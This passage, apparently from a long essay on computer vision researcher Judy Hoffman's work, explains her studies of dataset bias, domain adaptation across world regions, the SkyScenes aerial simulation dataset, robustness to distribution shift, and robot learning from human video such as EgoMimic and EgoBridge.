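On November 6, 2019, Hoffman appeared on a Georgia Tech panel with Rachel Cummings, who spoke on privacy and fairness, and Swati Gupta, who spoke on the mathematics of bias. Georgia Tech's *GT Experts Bring Diverse Perspectives* (2019) links to a recording and lists Hoffman's topic as analyzing fairness in computer vision systems, but it quotes only other participants.

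Hoffman lists similar talks for different audiences, including a workshop on fair face recognition and an event with the US Embassy in Paris, both in 2020. In 2022 she gave "The Impact of Dataset Bias" at a machine learning conference in April and at a Cisco workshop in August. Cisco also funded two of her projects on finding bias in models, with $307,514 for one she shared with her colleague Polo Chau and $158,716 for the other.

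The two talks most likely to set out her full argument are the March 2021 lecture in Munich and the June 2022 tutorial, "How do models fail and what can we do about it?" The only written records of them are titles and chapter headings. The Munich lecture may be more revealing, because TUM invited viewers to send questions for the speakers to answer.

The 2021 seminar abstract at least shows how she combined her subjects. Most of it covers methods for transferring a model from one visual environment to another, and it ends with bias against groups, which she says she will "touch on". This raises the question of whether the transfer methods also help with that bias.

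### Adaptation across regions of the world

Hoffman's group tested this in a case where unequal errors do come from distribution shift. In *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022) trained models on labeled images from richer regions (the source) and adapted them with unlabeled images from elsewhere (the target). They used two datasets. Dollar Street has photographs of household objects in people's homes, with North America and Europe as the source and Africa, Asia and South America as the target. GeoYFCC has photographs from the web, with North America as the source and Asia, Australia and South America as the target. The table shows average accuracy on target images.

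| Training | Dollar Street | GeoYFCC |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels, no adaptation | 54.7% | 42.9% |
| Matching average features | 55.8% | 43.5% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 54.8% | 42.6% |
| SENTRY | 55.7% | 42.6% |
| Learning from confident guesses | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| Target labels | 67.7% | 56.8% |

Domain-adversarial training, the approach Hoffman had promoted in 2018, brought almost no improvement, and SENTRY did little better. The best method was a simple one that trains the model on its own guesses about target images when it is at least 90% confident, but it closed only 31% of the gap on Dollar Street and 17% on GeoYFCC. These percentages may slightly understate how well the methods work, because the models with target labels also had more than twice as many labeled images, and part of their lead may come from the number of images rather than the region.

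Prabhu and colleagues identify two reasons for the failure. The first is that the same object can appear in different contexts. Most toothbrushes in the richer regions' photographs are in bathrooms, but elsewhere their surroundings vary far more, so a model that has learned to rely on the bathroom will miss them. The second is that a category can contain different objects in different places. Brooms make up a much larger share of "cleaning equipment" in the target regions, which puts a model that has mostly learned vacuum cleaners at a disadvantage. Among the 40 Dollar Street categories whose contents changed most, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.44 with how far the best adapted model fell behind the one with target labels.

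This second difficulty especially affects methods that learn from a model's own predictions, because a model trained on few brooms labeled as cleaning equipment is likely to mislabel brooms. Prabhu and colleagues add that homes can differ more within a region than between regions, for example because of income, and their comparison of continents does not measure that variation.

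## Simulated data, large pretrained models and robots: talks since 2023

Unlabeled photographs had closed less than a third of the gap between regions on Dollar Street. Hoffman still gave adaptation a central place in her 2023 talks, but as one of two problems. The abstract of her March 31 talk in Boston University's *CISE Seminar* (2023) lists "distribution generalization and adaptation". The part on generalization dealt with synthetic-to-real transfer, or training a model on computer-generated images and using it on real ones. The talk ended with ways to make large vision systems more efficient.

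The abstract does not mention unequal errors across groups of people, though Hoffman had said in her 2021 abstract that she would touch on them. She had not dropped the subject, since she gave a workshop talk called "Discovering and Interpreting Model Bias" in October 2023.

Hoffman had long been interested in simulated images. She spoke at Berkeley in 2017 on moving from simulation to real data, and CyCADA learned to label street scenes using images from a video game. But CyCADA also needed about 20,000 unlabeled photographs of real streets, which generalization methods have to work without.

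### Simulated images from the air

In Georgia Tech's September 2024 article *SKYSCENES Dataset Could Lead to Safe, Reliable Autonomous Flying Vehicles*, Hoffman explained that simulated images are useful because few labeled aerial photographs exist to teach a drone or flying car to tell a roof from a street. "You can't crowdsource it the same way you would standard internet images," she said. Collecting the images with drones would be slow and expensive, as collecting road images by car has been for the self-driving industry.

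Labeling is also slow. *SKYSCENES* (Khose, Pal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the interview, estimates that labeling every pixel of one high-resolution aerial image can take up to two hours. UAVid, a well-known real dataset of this kind, has only about 420 images, and labeling them could take 840 hours.

Hoffman's group instead used CARLA, a free driving simulator, and raised its camera into the air. They chose 70 viewpoints in each of eight virtual towns. They then recreated every view in five combinations of weather and daylight, from three heights (15, 35 and 60 meters) and at four camera angles, which gives

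$$70 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 \times 4 = 33{,}600$$

images. The simulator labels each pixel automatically. It can also put every car and pedestrian back in the same place, so that two images differ only in the weather. Nobody can do this with a real street, where the traffic has moved on by the time it rains. The group added extra pedestrians, because CARLA creates few and a person seen from above covers very few pixels. They also varied the camera's height and angle slightly at random, since a real drone never hovers exactly where it should.

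Models trained on SkyScenes did better on three real datasets than models trained on SynDrone, the most similar simulated collection. SynDrone has 72,000 images, more than twice as many as SkyScenes, so variety probably matters more here than quantity, although the collections also differ in other ways. Adding SkyScenes to real training images could also improve results, and pretraining on it helped when real images were scarce.

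Khose and colleagues write that recent methods had reduced the gap between simulated and real images, measured in mean IoU, to as little as 20% for street scenes, but that it reached 50% for aerial ones. The methods were meant to help models cope with unfamiliar settings, but they had been developed on street scenes and did not carry over well to aerial views. This is a reason to distrust any claim of general robustness that rests on driving data alone.

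In the interview, Hoffman warned about narrow training data. She said a model trained on 200 images will do well in the "closed-world initial setting", but if aerial vehicles flew around cities at other times of day or in other weather, "they would start to fail." Simulation is a good way to address part of this problem. It also addresses part of her 2022 argument about rare events, because a simulator can produce a thousand images of something a camera would catch once in ten years.

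But a simulator can only produce events that someone has thought to include. The five conditions in SkyScenes are clear noon, cloudy noon, rainy noon, clear sunset and clear night. They include no snow, fog or rain after dark. A model trained on SkyScenes may not handle rain and darkness together, even though its training data includes each separately.

### Large pretrained models

Another way to cover many conditions is to start from a large pretrained model. Hoffman gave two talks on such models, both called "Efficient Use of Foundation Models for Vision", at workshops of the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2024. One workshop was about data efficiency, and the other, Green-FOMO (Milan, September 30), was about the computing that foundation models require.

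Neither talk seems to have a published abstract. The best clue to the content is Green-FOMO's *Invited Speakers* page, which gives Token Merging as an example of her recent work. Many large vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and compare every token with every other. With 1,000 tokens, each layer makes a million comparisons. Token Merging combines similar tokens, such as those from several patches of the same blue sky. If it reduces 1,000 tokens to 500, the next layer needs only 250,000 comparisons.

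This is useful for a drone, which has to carry its own computer and needs results quickly. Hoffman also connects efficiency with access. In August 2024 she began leading a $1.2 million NSF project called "Democratizing Visual AI", which aims to make large vision models usable by people with few resources. The research statement on her website also mentions systems that benefit diverse people "even under resource constraints".

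But a more efficient model isn't necessarily more reliable. Hoffman's CV lists two papers from 2023 that bear more directly on reliability. "Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts" is about models that have few labeled examples to learn from. "Battle of the Backbones" is a large comparison of pretrained models across vision tasks. Its co-authors include Rama Chellappa and Tom Goldstein, who both questioned her at the National Academies in 2018. The models of 2023 are now several generations old, so these papers are of historical interest.

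A broader test came in January 2025. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, studied what happens when several things change at once, as when a car drives in a strange city in bad weather. They worked with three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** two properties go together in training but not in use. If every square in the training images is red, a model may learn to recognize squares by their color.
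- **Low data drift:** some properties are rare in training and common in use.
- **Unseen data shift:** some properties never appear in training at all.

They created 33 versions of the training data for each of five datasets, some with one kind of shift and some with two or three. Three real-world collections (animal photos from automatic cameras, satellite images and tumor slides) brought the total to 168 source-target pairs. They tested 26 methods on these pairs.

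Combined shifts usually did more harm than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it largely determined the result. Rain at night may therefore be hardly worse than night alone if darkness is the main difficulty. Simple alterations of the training images performed best overall, ahead of algorithms designed specifically for generalization. Hoffman's group also alters training images in its 2023 method for synthetic-to-real generalization, which changes the frequency content of simulated images. Jeon and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

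Six of the 26 entries were pretrained models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, that classified the images without further training. They did well on the simple datasets even under distribution shift, but much worse on complex real-world images. This suggests that scale had not solved the problem by then, but the evidence is limited. The six models never trained on the source images, so the difference between source and target can't explain their errors. They may have done badly because tumor slides are hard to read or because their training data contained few of them, and only the second would be dataset bias. All six also date from 2024 or earlier, and the result doesn't show how the much stronger models that have replaced them would do.

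A survey from August 2025 is less helpful. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) write that foundation models can be vulnerable to distribution shift, but their own demonstrations use models trained on ImageNet, a far smaller dataset than the one used to train CLIP.

Hoffman has said little in public about AI outside computer vision. In April 2023 she was on a panel called "Safety and Hype in AI" at a Georgia Tech robotics symposium, but no account of the discussion seems to have been published. The feature in Georgia Trend quotes her only on jobs. It quotes a colleague, Srijan Kumar, calling the prospect of AI killing everyone "a bit far-fetched", but does not give Hoffman's opinion on this.

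### Robots that learn from human video

By 2025 Hoffman was applying the same ideas to robots. The program of a June 2025 workshop on uncertainty in computer vision lists her talk as "Bridging the Gap: Robust Robot Learning from Human Video". The title of her other 2025 workshop talk is not on record.

Hoffman was already moving toward robotics in November 2023, when she spoke at a robot-learning workshop in Atlanta. The *final program* lists her talk as "Reliable Vision for a Changing World", a title she had used before, but her CV lists it as "From Visual Generalization to Robotics Generalization". She may have adapted a standard talk to a new audience.

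The 2025 talk has no published abstract, but two papers from her collaboration with Danfei Xu at Georgia Tech fit its title closely. Both are about imitation learning, in which a person usually steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the robot's camera images and arm movements. A model called a policy then learns to predict the movements from the images. The method works, but someone has to operate a robot for every minute of data. Glasses with cameras can instead record people doing tasks they already do every day without a robot, such as folding laundry and washing dishes.

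*EgoMimic* (2024), led by Hoffman's doctoral student Simar Kareer, used such glasses to film tasks from the wearer's viewpoint and track the wearer's hands in three dimensions. The team built an inexpensive two-armed robot that moves much like a person, and trained one policy on human and robot data together. An extra hour of human data improved the policy significantly more than an extra hour of robot data. Kareer told Georgia Tech that humanoid robots could be developed for any industry that allows such recordings. That claim goes well beyond the experiments, which covered a small set of manipulation tasks.

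Human and robot data differ because a hand doesn't look like a gripper, people work two to three times as fast as a remotely operated robot, and only the robot has wrist cameras. *EgoMimic* reduced these differences manually, for instance by masking parts of the image and rescaling the movements. The following year, Punamiya, Patel and colleagues (2025), with Hoffman and Xu among the senior authors, argued in *EgoBridge* that large gaps remained. When they trained a policy on both kinds of data, its features often formed separate human and robot clusters, so it could apply little of what it had learned from people to controlling the robot.

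They treat this as domain adaptation, with human data as the plentiful source and robot data as the scarce target. The problem is much easier than in 2018 in one respect, because both datasets have labels. The labels are movements, which the equipment records automatically.

Matching the two clusters as a whole, as domain-adversarial training does, could put a human reaching left on top of a robot reaching right. This is the old problem of cars and bicycles. EgoBridge uses the movements to prevent it. For each robot clip, it looks for the human clip with the most similar movement, using a measure called dynamic time warping:

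$$\mathrm{DTW}(a^H, a^R) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} \lVert a^H_i - a^R_j \rVert^2$$

Here $a^H_i$ is the position of the hand at moment $i$, $a^R_j$ is the position of the gripper at moment $j$, and $\pi$ pairs the moments in order and may pair one moment with several. Suppose a hand moves through positions 0, 2, 4, 4 and a gripper makes the same movement more slowly, through 0, 0, 2, 4. Comparing them moment by moment gives a difference of $0 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 8$. Time warping pairs the hand's 0 with both of the gripper's zeros, and the difference falls to 0.

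The next step is optimal transport, which matches a batch of human clips with a batch of robot clips in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. The penalty for matching human clip $i$ with robot clip $j$ is normally $D_{ij}$, the squared distance between their features. If $i$ is the human clip whose movement is most similar to that of $j$, the penalty is only $\lambda D_{ij}$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive number.

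An example with two left reaches and two right reaches shows why the discount matters. Suppose the features are badly arranged, so that $D$ is 4 between the two left reaches and 4 between the two right reaches, but only 1 between a left reach and a right one. Without the discount, matching left with right gives a total of $1 + 1 = 2$ and the correct matching gives 8, so training would pull the wrong clips together. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the correct matching gives only $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ and is chosen instead. Training then changes the features to reduce the total for the chosen matching, while the policy continues to learn from the recorded movements. The actual algorithm uses a smoothed version, in which a clip can be matched partly with several others.

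In three real-world tasks, EgoBridge raised the robot's success rate by up to 44 percentage points over other methods that also used human data. It also handled some objects, scenes and tasks that appeared only in the human recordings and on which the other methods failed entirely.

That last result is the most impressive and a little surprising, because optimal transport in this form has to match every clip with something. If half the human clips show a task that the robot has never performed, half of the matches will be between different tasks, much as perfectly matched features forced false alarms when pedestrians were rarer in the target. The damage may be small in practice because a new task often consists of familiar movements. The robot also wore the same model of glasses as the people, at about the height of an adult's head, so the experiments don't show how well the method copes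 with a different camera, which is a common source of trouble.

Three months after EgoBridge, Hoffman co-authored a paper that suggests this kind of alignment may be less necessary. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) studied large models that take in images and written instructions and produce robot movements. They used a simple method to add human video to the training, and varied the diversity of the earlier robot training. Robots benefited from the human video only once the earlier training covered enough scenes, tasks and types of robot. The video then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human data.

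Their explanation is that diverse pretraining leads a model to represent human and robot data in similar ways, without a separate step to align them. EgoBridge had found separate clusters, but its policies had a much narrower range of robot experience, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that alignment helps most when a group has little robot data. For the large models, the evidence favors scale, at least on this gap. But Kareer and colleagues relied on varied robot data, which Punamiya and colleagues had called "economically and practically intractable" to collect.
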